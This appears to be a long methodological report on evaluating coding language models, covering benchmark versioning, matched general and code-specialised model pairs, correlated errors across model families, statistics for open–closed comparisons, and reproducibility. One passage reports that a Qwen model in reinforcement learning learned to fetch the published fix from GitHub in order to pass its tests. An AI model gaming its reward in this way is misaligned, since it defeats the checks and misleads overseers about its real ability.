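| First (3.0 to 4.0) | Tasks, prompts, tools or computing resources | Rerun the models |
| Second (4.0 to 4.1) | Tests or other grading rules | Regrade the saved work |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation and other details that don't affect scores | Reuse the scores |

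Under this rule, nobody should compare a score from version 2.1 with one from version 4.0. Regrading takes far fewer resources than running the agents again, but it is possible only if evaluators kept the agents' work.

Composite scores also stop being comparable when their component benchmarks change. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, version 2.1 of the index no longer includes DeepSWE and averages Terminal-Bench 4.1 and two other benchmarks. GPT-5.5's score of 76 from June therefore can't be compared with a current score.

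Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different selections of tasks. Epoch AI's selection from SWE-bench Verified has 484 of the 500 tasks, OpenAI's has 477, and the one Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 3.7 has 489. A model that solved all of Epoch AI's tasks and none of the 16 omitted ones would score 3.2 percentage points higher than on the full set. The maximum difference for OpenAI's selection is 4.6 points. The real effect of Epoch AI's omissions is probably far smaller, since at least one model has solved 11 of the 16. Epoch AI also numbers the versions of its own set-up. The February 2026 upgrade became version 2.0.0, and Epoch AI's default chart leaves out all older scores.

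## Comparing general models with code-specialised ones

Some studies compare how well a group of general models and a group of code-specialised ones write functions or fix bugs. Even if every task is sound, the result may have little to do with specialisation, because the groups usually differ in many other ways. The best evidence comes from comparing a code-specialised model with the general model its developer started from.

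### How developers specialise a model

Developers usually start from the weights of a general model and add some or all of four kinds of training:

- **Continued pretraining.** The model goes on learning to predict the next token, but mostly on code. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, describe taking Meta's general model Llama 2, which had seen 2 trillion tokens, and training it on 500 billion more, 85% of them code.
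- **Fill-in-the-middle training.** The training software cuts a file into a beginning, a middle and an end, moves the middle to the last position and marks each part. The model learns to write the missing middle after reading the code on both sides, as an editor's autocomplete function needs it to do.
- **Instruction tuning.** The model learns from examples of requests and good answers. For Code Llama, Llama 2 wrote 62,000 interview-style questions. A small Code Llama model then wrote tests and ten solutions for each distinct question, and the researchers kept the first solution that passed. This produced about 14,000 examples.
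- **Reinforcement learning on tests.** The model attempts a task and earns a reward if its code passes. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of about 800,000 bug-fixing tasks, which Alibaba's Qwen team made by planting bugs in working code.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to find leaked answers. In the Qwen team's training runs, the model learned to reconnect a project to GitHub and download the published fix, until the team blocked such commands. If a code-specialised model learns to do this, open internet access during a benchmark would raise its score more than a general model's. In Cursor's test on SWE-bench Pro, restricting access lowered the score of its own Composer 2.5 more than that of Claude Opus 4.8. This fits the pattern, but two models are weak evidence.

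### Matched pairs

General and code-specialised models often differ in size, release date, developer, base model, context length and expected prompt format. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) chose its code models, which included a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama and a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama derivative, for their high HumanEval scores. This is a sensible way to find good debugging models, but it can't show what specialisation contributes because it selects code models that are already good at coding.

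Differences in model size can hide most of the effect of code specialisation. On HumanEval, specialisation added 21 points to Llama 2's score at 7 billion parameters and 23 points at 70 billion. But comparing the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, which solved 33.5% of the problems, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which solved 30.5%, shows a difference of only 3 points.

Comparing a matched pair of models avoids this problem. Both have the same ancestor and size, but only one has had extra training on code. Ideally they also have the same instruction tuning and context length. The design works for other tasks too. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) used the general, code and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 to study search.

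### Llama 2 and Code Llama

Code Llama is the classic example of a general model specialised for code. Each version started from the weights of the Llama 2 model of the same size and kept its architecture. The table shows the share of problems each model solved at the first attempt. MBPP is a set of basic Python problems, and the last column gives the average score on HumanEval translated into six other programming languages.

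| Parameters | HumanEval | MBPP | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 12.2% → 33.5% | 20.8% → 41.4% | 8.3% → 26.3% |
| 13 billion | 20.1% → 36.0% | 27.6% → 47.0% | 11.4% → 30.6% |
| 34 billion | 22.6% → 48.8% | 33.8% → 55.0% | 18.0% → 36.4% |
| 70 billion | 30.5% → 53.0% | 45.4% → 62.4% | 24.4% → 45.3% |

These are Meta's own figures, but gains of 16 to 26 points at every size are far too large to be chance. Code Llama also had more total training than Llama 2, so a stricter test would train Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of ordinary text. Code probably explains most of the gain, because only 80 billion of Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens were code, and Code Llama was trained on more than five times as much.

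General training also helped with code. Rozière and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model on the same code-heavy data as Code Llama, but started from scratch rather than from a general model. By the end, it predicted code only as well as Code Llama had about halfway through its training on that data.

Some parts of Code Llama's specialisation slightly lowered its scores on short problems. Fill-in-the-middle training lowered them by about 0.6 points on average for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.1 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Training on longer inputs lowered them by another 0.5 points on HumanEval and 1.9 on MBPP. These tests cover functions and contest problems, so they don't show whether Code Llama was better than Llama 2 at repairing a whole codebase.

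### Qwen's general and Coder models

The general and code-specialised Qwen2.5 models of 2024 are less well matched than they look, because their training data overlap. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes training Qwen2.5 models on more than 5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. But according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024), the general models were also trained on the Coder's pretraining data and instruction examples. Comparing the two would therefore underestimate the effect of that data.

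Hui and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on what abilities a model can lose through specialisation. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Coder model on different mixtures of data and measured its scores.

| Training data | Common coding tests | BigCodeBench (code) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% code | 49.8 | 40.3 | 23.8 | 42.8 |
| 70% code, 20% text, 10% mathematics | 48.3 | 38.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 |

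Hui and colleagues write that the mixture did better than training with more code. This is true of the average over all subjects, but training on code alone gave coding scores up to 2 points higher. The mixture scored 41 points higher in mathematics and 20 higher in general knowledge, so their choice makes sense. A "code-specialised" model may therefore have learned from trillions of tokens, almost a third of which weren't code.

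The best recent pair for comparing a general model with a code-specialised one is Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Both have 80 billion parameters, use 3 billion of them for each token and come from the same pretrained base. The table also includes an older code model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has six times as many parameters.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Qwen3-Next (general) | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Change within the pair |
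|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus (short functions) | 86.7 | 89.0 | 86.6 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 44.9 | 51.8 | 58.9 | +7.1 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 60.4 | 52.9 | 66.2 | +13.3 |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries) | 64.2 | 66.6 | 63.6 | −3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | – | 80.9 | 80.5 | −0.4 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | – | 69.6 | 83.1 | +13.4 |

On LiveCodeBench, specialisation adds 7 points within the matched pair. An unmatched comparison of the older code model with the general Qwen3-Next would wrongly suggest that specialisation does harm, because the code model scores 7 points lower.

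The Coder model improved on harder problems and on editing, and its small losses on short functions may be due to chance. Knowledge scores barely changed. The Qwen team attributes the large gain in mathematics to reasoning skills learned from code, but the extra training also included web pages about mathematics, which could explain part of it. The two models also had different post-training (the stages after pretraining), and the Coder's data ran to the end of September 2025. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole training process. All the figures come from the developer.

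The Qwen team built Qwen3-Coder-Next for agents, and it resolved about 71% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with each of three scaffolds. But the team's report leaves the model's general counterpart, Qwen3-Next, out of its tables of repository and terminal tasks, so those tables don't show how much specialisation contributed to the 71%.

### An independent test on repository tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues designed their study to measure random variation, but their runs on SWE-bench Verified include both Qwen3-32B, a general model, and DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training on coding. DeepSWE-preview is a model, not the benchmark called DeepSWE.

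At the recommended temperatures, specialisation added 15 points in nano-agent and 10.5 in R2E-Gym. At temperature zero, it added only 4 points in nano-agent and lowered the score by 3.1 points in R2E-Gym. The differences are too large to be variation between runs, so an evaluator who set every model's temperature to zero to treat them equally could have concluded from R2E-Gym that training on code made this model worse.

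The size of the gain also depends on the scaffold. The Qwen team found that training a model in one scaffold improved its results in that scaffold but carried over only weakly to others. Some of a code-specialised model's gain may therefore come from learning to use a particular set of tools rather than from learning to program.

### GPT-5 and its Codex versions

OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex as versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 optimised for agentic coding. Each would make a good matched pair with its general model, but OpenAI keeps the details of their training secret. GPT-5.3 offers no such pair because OpenAI released a Codex variant but no general reasoning model with that number, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro*.

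OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* compares GPT-5.3-Codex with the general models before and after it. The scores are OpenAI's own.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 (general) | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 55.6% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 47.3% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| GDPval (professional work) | 70.9% | 70.9% | 83.0% |
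| FinanceAgent | 59.5% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2 by 15 points on terminal tasks and by only 1 on repository tasks. It was also a newer model, so the table doesn't show whether these gains came from specialisation or general progress. For the same reason, the table doesn't show whether specialisation caused the model's only clear loss to GPT-5.2, on finance tasks.

GPT-5.4 scored about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex on coding tasks. It trailed by 2.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, or two of 89 tasks, and its lead on SWE-bench Pro was smaller than the likely error. It led by 12 points on professional work. These comparisons also depend on settings. OpenAI had earlier reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified, but a new option that preserves image resolution raised the score to 74.0%.

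Codex models were also harder for outsiders to include in comparisons. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-5-Codex and its successors only under the newer Responses API, while the general GPT-5 models also worked with Chat Completions, the format that many testing programs use. In early 2026, Willison noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex was missing from an updated SWE-bench leaderboard and suggested it might not have been available through the API yet.

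### Whether the category still exists

OpenAI has largely stopped separating code models from general ones. GPT-5.3-Codex reached the API on 24 February 2026. Nine days later OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which it described as its first mainline reasoning model to include GPT-5.3-Codex's coding ability. It said this was partly to simplify the choice of model in Codex. The changelog lists no new Codex model between then and early November. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.3-Codex on 1 April 2027 and recommends the general GPT-6 Sol as its replacement. It still makes specialised models for other fields, including GPT-6 Rosalind for biology, released in October, and GPT-6 Cyber for security, released in November.

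Among other developers, the Qwen team still kept a separate Coder line in March 2026, and Cursor sells a coding model, Composer, for use in its code editor. Anthropic and Google compete on coding benchmarks with their general models, Claude and Gemini.

General models now receive much of the training that used to define code models. Qwen2.5's training data included data from Qwen2.5-Coder, and GPT-5.4 incorporates the abilities of a Codex model. Calling a leading closed model "general" therefore no longer implies that it lacks special training in code, and outsiders can't measure how much each one received. The distinction is still useful for models that complete code in an editor and for smaller open-weight models, where extra code training can produce a strong coding model that is cheap to run.

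Llama 2 was trained on little code, so specialising it for code could improve it much more than it could improve a current general model. Comparisons of general and code-specialised models from 2023 or 2024 therefore shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026.

### Prompt formats for different kinds of model

Evaluators often give every model the same prompt, but the format may suit only some of them. A base model, which has had no instruction tuning, continues the text it is given. It does well when the prompt is the beginning of a function but may fail when the prompt is a request in a conversation. An instruction-tuned model is trained to answer such requests.

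Instruction tuning can affect a model's score as much as code specialisation does. On HumanEval, the 32-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5-Coder solved 65.9% of problems and the instruction-tuned version solved 92.7%. GPT-4o scored 92.1%, so the code model could look far worse than GPT-4o or about equal to it, depending on which version the evaluator chose. Instruction tuning can also lower scores, as it did for the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, which fell from 48.8% to 41.5%.

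Examples in the prompt can make up for missing training. Rozière and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama that had received general instruction tuning but had not been trained on a set of 14,000 coding examples. It solved 46.2% of MBPP problems with three worked examples in the prompt and 20.4% with none. A version that was also trained on the coding examples solved 49.4% and 40.2%. Much of the difference came from whether the model put its answer in the required format.

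Chat models have the opposite problem with infilling, where a model fills in missing code at the cursor. Some infilling benchmarks accept only an exact match with the missing line, so a chat model that adds an explanation or repeats the surrounding code fails even if its code is right. A model that never learned the markers for the beginning, middle and end of the code may also treat them as ordinary text.

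Prompt format affects results even for models trained to infill code. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama filled in 72.7% of missing Python lines when the prompt put the code after the gap first, and 67.6% when it put the code before the gap first. When the gaps started and ended at random points, the same change of order made the results much worse. The Qwen team got better results from Qwen3-Coder-Next by asking for a search-and-replace edit than by putting the infilling markers inside a chat message.

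Agents also need to write tool calls in their scaffold's format. The Qwen team tested this with the prompts and formats of five coding tools, and the table shows the share of correctly formatted calls.

| Model | Lowest of the five | Highest of the five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 83% | 98% | 92.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0% | 100% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 84% | 49.3% |

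This is a private benchmark, and the Qwen team had trained its model on many such formats, so the test may favour that model. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, still did slightly better than Qwen's. A comparison using only GLM-4.7's worst format would measure almost nothing about its programming ability.

General models also respond differently to the same prompting technique. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested five techniques on 218 Python functions with older and newer GPT, Qwen and Mistral models. Worked examples still helped the newer Qwen model considerably, while structured prompts did little for the newer GPT model or lowered its score. These models are now old, so the direction of the effects may have changed. To test for this problem, an evaluator can try a few suitable prompts with each model on practice tasks, then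 use each model's best prompt on the benchmark.

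## From a selection of models to a general claim

Meta's comparison of Llama 2 with Code Llama showed that extra training on code helped one family of models in 2023. Papers on coding often generalise from results for specific models to claims about "open models", "code models" or "language models". Whether that generalisation is sound depends on how the researchers chose their models. More tasks and more runs make each tested model's score more precise, but they add no information about untested models.

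### How studies choose their models

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAMGen*, present a method for writing commit messages, the short notes that developers attach to code changes. They tested it with two open models, both from DeepSeek, and one closed model, GPT-5.4, so each group represents only one developer.

To tell whether the method helps a model, we need that model's scores with and without it, but Xiong and colleagues tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 without it. The table shows BLEU scores for Java code. BLEU measures word overlap with the developer's own message.

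| Model | Code change only | With CAMGen |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.71 | 11.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Not tested | 13.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | Not tested | 12.75 |

The paper gives no score for GPT-5.4 without the method, so the model might have scored 12.75 anyway. The evidence for DeepSeek-V3.2 is good, since its scores rose in all 15 combinations of programming language and metric. The conclusion that the method shows "strong model adaptability" therefore rests on one model. The paper's section on external validity is more cautious and leaves open whether the gains extend to other models.

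Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 models descriptions of recent changes to Python libraries and asked for code that uses the changed functions. They chose models whose training data ended before December 2023, wanted several sizes per series, and mixed open and closed models "to ensure the generalizability" of the findings. These criteria are sensible for studying the effect of size, but only one of the 11 models, GPT-4o mini, is closed. Two of the three open series come from DeepSeek, which made one of them by training Qwen models on the output of its R1 model. Ashik and colleagues acknowledge that other families and newer models may behave differently.

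The choice of model can determine the result. *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six "representative" models on software packages that build on one type of processor but fail on another. For 163 packages being moved from x86 to Arm processors, the table shows the share that each model repaired.

| Model | Type | Packages repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 63.2% |
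| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-max | Closed | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open-weight | 8.0% |

A study whose only closed model was GPT-5 would have found a 55-point gap between closed and open models. If it had used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead, the gap would have been under 2 points, or three packages. Claude scored low partly because it typically edited files only in the first of its three attempts, then uploaded the same package again. The closed average also depends on the weighting, because half of the six models come from OpenAI. It is 26.5% if every model counts equally and 20.7% if every developer does.

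In *The Hidden Methodological Layer*, Gomes, Palomba and colleagues (2026) examined 50 software engineering studies that used language models as research tools. They found that the studies substantially underreported the resulting threats to validity, including dependence on the chosen model.

### What the models are a sample of

A sample can represent a population only if the researchers can say what the population is. Trott (2025) raises this problem for interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside models, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Trott asks which other models are likely to have a mechanism that researchers find in GPT-2. The paper defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and Trott points out that nobody has established what a representative sample of such instances would be.

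For coding comparisons, the easiest population to define is a dated list, such as every model that a given service offered on 1 December 2026. An evaluator can test all of them or draw a random sample, which is representative in the strict sense, and the result then holds for that list. But readers usually want to know about a kind of model, including models they will be able to buy next year. A strictly representative sample of a kind is impossible because no list of all its members exists, and a handful of companies that learn from one another's methods decide what to build and release. Recent closed models also last only about 12 to 17 months, so much of the population may be gone by the time a paper appears.

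Trott suggests asking which aspects of a finding carry over from one model to another, and which design properties predict that they will. For mechanisms, he proposes five aspects: whether, in two models, a component does the same job, appears at the same point in training, is in the same place, connects to other components in the same way, and corresponds to the same region of the weights.

He tested two of these on Pythia, a set of small open models. For each of four sizes, he compared nine versions that differed only in their random starting point. He looked for attention heads (components that draw information from earlier tokens) that focus on the immediately preceding token. These heads emerged at about the same point in every version, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied much more. Larger models developed them earlier.

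A finding about coding models can generalise in part. The order of two models may stay the same across scaffolds while the gap between them changes, as most tests that crossed models with scaffolds found. However, much of Trott's method can't be applied to coding models. Developers of closed models don't disclose the architecture and training data, which are the properties most likely to predict whether a finding holds elsewhere, and no developer offers nine versions of a leading model that differ only in their starting weights.

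### Why 12 models can count as five or six

Statistical formulas for samples usually assume independent observations, but language models are not independent of each other. Some are derived from the same earlier model's weights, and most are trained on overlapping collections of web pages and GitHub code. Developers also train models on the output of other models (distillation), which can link models from different companies.

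Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups. For n models in families of m:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two models from the same family. With 12 models in families of three and a ρ of 0.6, the effective number of models is 12 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 5.5. It would be 12 if results within a family were uncorrelated, and 4, the number of families, if they were always identical.

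The same problem arises when one model supplies several rows of data. *DevBench* (2026) reports correlations between categories of coding tasks over 54 pairs of model and programming language, but these pairs include only nine models. With six languages per model and the same ρ of 0.6, the 54 rows would carry as much information as 13.5 independent rows.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often pairs of models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

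| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

In the Hugging Face data, with other features held equal, agreement between two models was 6.6 points higher if they had the same developer and 7.6 points higher if they had the same architecture. Both effects are small compared with the average pair's agreement, which was 30 points above chance, so grouping models by family removes only part of the dependence. Family labels can also miss models that behave alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

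Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure that corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make errors independently would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions, so observed agreement of 82% gives a k of zero. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by using the models' answer probabilities and counting different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, they found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

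These studies use multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few ways to be wrong. The simpler measure also works for coding. Three models each solved 33 of 95 tasks on Senior SWE-Bench, and pairs of them agreed on 70.5% of the tasks on average. Independent models with those scores would agree on 54.7%, so k is about 0.35. The overlap is clear, but much of it may arise because some tasks are harder for all models.

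Agreement among several models is weaker evidence when the models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula for effective n, the three models' forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. Similarly, if five models all fail a coding task, their failures are much weaker evidence that language models can't do it than five independent failures would be. The models may also have failed because the task's tests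 are faulty.

To estimate ρ for an open–closed comparison, researchers need to know how much average scores vary between families of the same kind. Question-by-question correlations shouldn't be used as the ρ for a comparison of average scores, because two models can fail on the same tasks and still have very different scores, and a difficulty that all models share cancels out when one group is compared with another.

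Researchers can choose more varied models by looking at behaviour instead of company names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how many patterns two models' texts share by measuring how well a compression program could shrink the texts together. After a correction for chance, the least similar pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar ones. They also avoided the common error of treating pairs as independent. Each of the 38 models appears in 37 of the 703 pairs, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole models instead of pairs.

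### Open against closed with four families

An invented example shows how much the grouping matters. An evaluator tests three models from each of two closed and two open-weight families.

| Family | Type | Scores | Family mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closed | 69, 72, 75 | 72 |
| B | Closed | 63, 66, 69 | 66 |
| C | Open-weight | 60, 63, 66 | 63 |
| D | Open-weight | 56, 59, 62 | 59 |

The closed models average 69 and the open ones 61, a gap of 8 points. An evaluator who treats the 12 models as independent gets a 95% interval of 8 ± 5.0 and reports that closed models are significantly better.

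But a claim about closed and open models in general depends on how much model families differ, and there are only two families of each kind. The variance of the family means is 18 for closed models and 8 for open ones, an average of 13. The standard error of the gap is √(13 × (1/2 + 1/2)), or 3.6 points. With so few families, the variance estimate is very uncertain, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval becomes 8 ± 15.5, or −7.5 to 23.5, so the data don't show which kind is better.

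Testing more models from the same families would hardly help. Even an unlimited number from each would shrink the margin only to about ±13.6. Adding families would help much more. If the variation between families stayed the same, the margin would be ±8.2 with three families on each side and ±6.2 with four.

Real data can be even less informative. For models that also had the documentation, Ashik and colleagues report how often code that attempted to use a library change actually ran. Two of their four model series are code-specialised, DeepSeek-Coder (75.8%) and Code Llama (61.6%), and two are general, GPT-4o mini (76.6%) and the Qwen models trained on R1's output (60.3%). The code-specialised series average 68.7% and the general ones 68.5%, a difference of 0.2 points. By the same calculation, the margin around that difference is about ±46 points, so the study can't support any general claim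 about specialisation, including the claim that it makes no difference.

These wide intervals apply to a claim about closed and open models in general, which has to cover families that the evaluator has not tested or that don't exist yet. If A, B, C and D are the only families on sale, the evaluator has tested the whole current population, and the gap of 8 points is a fact about that population, apart from noise in the scores. That gap may be all that matters to a buyer choosing today.

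### Mixed models

Real samples are rarely as tidy as three models per family. A mixed model, a regression that combines fixed effects with random ones, can handle uneven groups:

score = baseline + effect of being open + family effect + model effect

The analyst estimates a single value for the effect of being open, which is a fixed effect. Family effects are random, so the analyst treats the tested families as draws from a larger set and estimates how much they vary. In the invented example, the variance is 10 between families and 9 between models within a family, so the estimated ρ is 10 / (10 + 9), or 0.53. If results for individual tasks are available, the analyst can also add a random effect for each task and project.

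The method can't make up for having too few families. Four families give a very poor estimate of the variance between families, and an analyst who used the usual multiplier of 1.96 would get 8 ± 7.1 and wrongly report a significant gap. Corrections for small samples matter a great deal here.

A mixed model also can't show that openness caused a gap, because open and closed models differ in size, budget, country and release date. DeepSeek V3, the open model in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, first appeared about eight months before GPT-5. An analyst can add release date and size to the regression, but data from four families can support almost no extra variables, and developers rarely publish the size of closed models. Comparing open and closed models from one developer removes some of these differences. Alibaba, for example, sells Qwen3-max as a closed model and releases the weights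 of other Qwen models. But a company may well keep its strongest model closed, which would bias this comparison too.

### Regularities that do generalise

Some findings about one family of models do, however, apply to others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the benchmark scores of dozens of public models from many families. Three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. Families differed in how efficiently they turned computing power into ability, but the relation between general ability and performance on harder tasks was similar enough across families to predict stronger models' results from those of weaker ones.

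Epoch AI's Capabilities Index depends on a similar regularity. It gives each model one ability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then predicts the score from an S-shaped curve:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI can place models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others.

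These regularities support claims such as "a model with much higher general ability will probably fix more bugs". They are much less useful for close comparisons. If scores across a wide range of models have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 3% of variance that the common factors leave unexplained corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Many disputed gaps between leading models are smaller than that. Coding ability is also made up of different skills. In *DevBench*, success at using programming interfaces had a correlation of only 0.16 with success at understanding the purpose of a piece of code.

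Findings about how to use a model may not carry over to other models at all. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly their presence in a prompt affected each model's output. The rankings were almost unrelated between model families, with a correlation of 0.12 between Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B and −0.04 between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. The only clear correlation, 0.44, was between o3 and GPT-4o mini, both from OpenAI. A prompting technique that works on three related models may therefore fail on a model from another family.

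### Estimates of the open–closed gap

The table gives the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model in five tests. The figures for library updates are the share of all 270 tasks on which a model wrote code that used the update and ran. Harbor-Index is the set of 82 hard tasks that Shi and colleagues ran in two kinds of scaffold.

| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
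|---|---|---|---|
| Package repair, x86 to Arm | GPT-5, 63.2% | DeepSeek V3, 8.0% | 55.2 |
| Library updates, with documentation | GPT-4o mini, 72.2% | DeepSeek-Coder 33B, 69.3% | 3.0 |
| Harbor-Index, developer's scaffold or Claude Code | GPT-5.5, 28.0% | GLM 5.2, 8.5% | 19.5 |
| Harbor-Index, common scaffold | GPT-5.5, 19.5% | GLM 5.2, 9.8% | 9.7 |
| Real-SWE (ten tasks) | Claude Fable 5.1, 38.8% | GLM 5.3, 28.8% | 10.0 |
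| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Claude Opus 5, 99.4% | Kimi K3, 97.5% | 1.9 |

A closed model leads every time, which is reasonable evidence that the best closed model is usually ahead. But the lead ranges from 2 to 55 points, so no single number describes it. The smallest lead comes from a nearly saturated benchmark, and the largest from a test with only one large open-weight model. The choice of metric can also change which model wins. On Ashik and colleagues' own measure, which excludes answers that ignored the update, the open DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B beats GPT-4o mini by 79.1% to 76.6%.

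Other estimates measure the gap as the number of months open-weight models take to match a score a closed model has already reached. In October 2025, Epoch AI used its index to estimate an average lag of about three months. Such a figure compares only the leading model on each side, so it can't show that open models are generally worse. It also depends on test conditions. If the best closed score rises by 2 points a month, an unreliable host that lowers an open model's score by 4 points adds two months to its apparent lag.

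In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI grouped the models by country, and the American group included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so the comparison doesn't measure the gap between open and closed models. All the Chinese models came from one developer, so the results also can't show how much open-weight families vary. The evaluation supports a conclusion about DeepSeek's models of that time, which are now more than a year old.

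### A ladder of claims

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) argues that stronger claims in psychological research on language models should require more evidence, and that they must also meet the requirements for weaker claims. The same principle works for coding, so each claim in the table generally needs the evidence for the claims above it as well as its own.

| Claim | Coding example | What it needs |
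|---|---|---|
| This configuration did X | An agent resolved 300 of these 500 tasks | A record of the whole configuration, and sound tests |
| This model does X | The model resolves about 60% of such tasks | Repeated runs, error bars that cover the choice of tasks, and more than one scaffold |
| This family does X | The family's models do better when they have documentation | Several sizes and releases, each with its own baseline |
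| The models on this list do X | The open-weight models on sale on 1 December score lower than the closed ones | A dated list, tests of every model or a random draw, and a stated way of weighting them |
| Models of this kind do X | Open-weight models score lower than closed ones | Many families on each side, with family as a random factor |
| They do X because of their kind | Extra training on code raises resolve rates | Matched pairs in several families |
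| All such models do X, including future ones | Any model with this much general ability can fix this type of bug | A regularity or mechanism that predicts results for new models, and successful predictions for models released later |

By these standards, Xiong and colleagues can make a claim about DeepSeek-V3.2, and Ashik and colleagues can make claims about each open model series they studied. Neither study comes close to supporting a claim about open or closed models in general. A claim about all models is the hardest to support, and a single well-documented exception is enough to refute it.

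## What happened when published studies were run again

Researchers can repeat a published study in two ways. They can rerun it, giving the same model the same tasks to check whether the original results were right, or retest it with a newer model to see whether the conclusion still holds. Only a failed rerun casts doubt on the original work, since a prompting technique may have helped GPT-3.5 in 2023 even if it does nothing for a current model. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a team that doesn't know which model snapshot a study used, or can no longer access it, has to choose another.

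### Five reruns of studies from 2024

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) started with 85 studies that ran experiments with language models, all published at the 2024 ICSE and ASE, two leading software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. The team partly reproduced two of the five and couldn't fully reproduce any.

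They ran each study up to 30 times or until the cost reached $500. To judge whether a published score was plausible, they applied a method called the Bayesian bootstrap to the rerun scores:

1. Give each rerun score a random weight, so that some count more than others.
2. Find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the weighted scores.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results to get a 95% interval.
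4. Count the published score as reproducible if it lies inside the interval.

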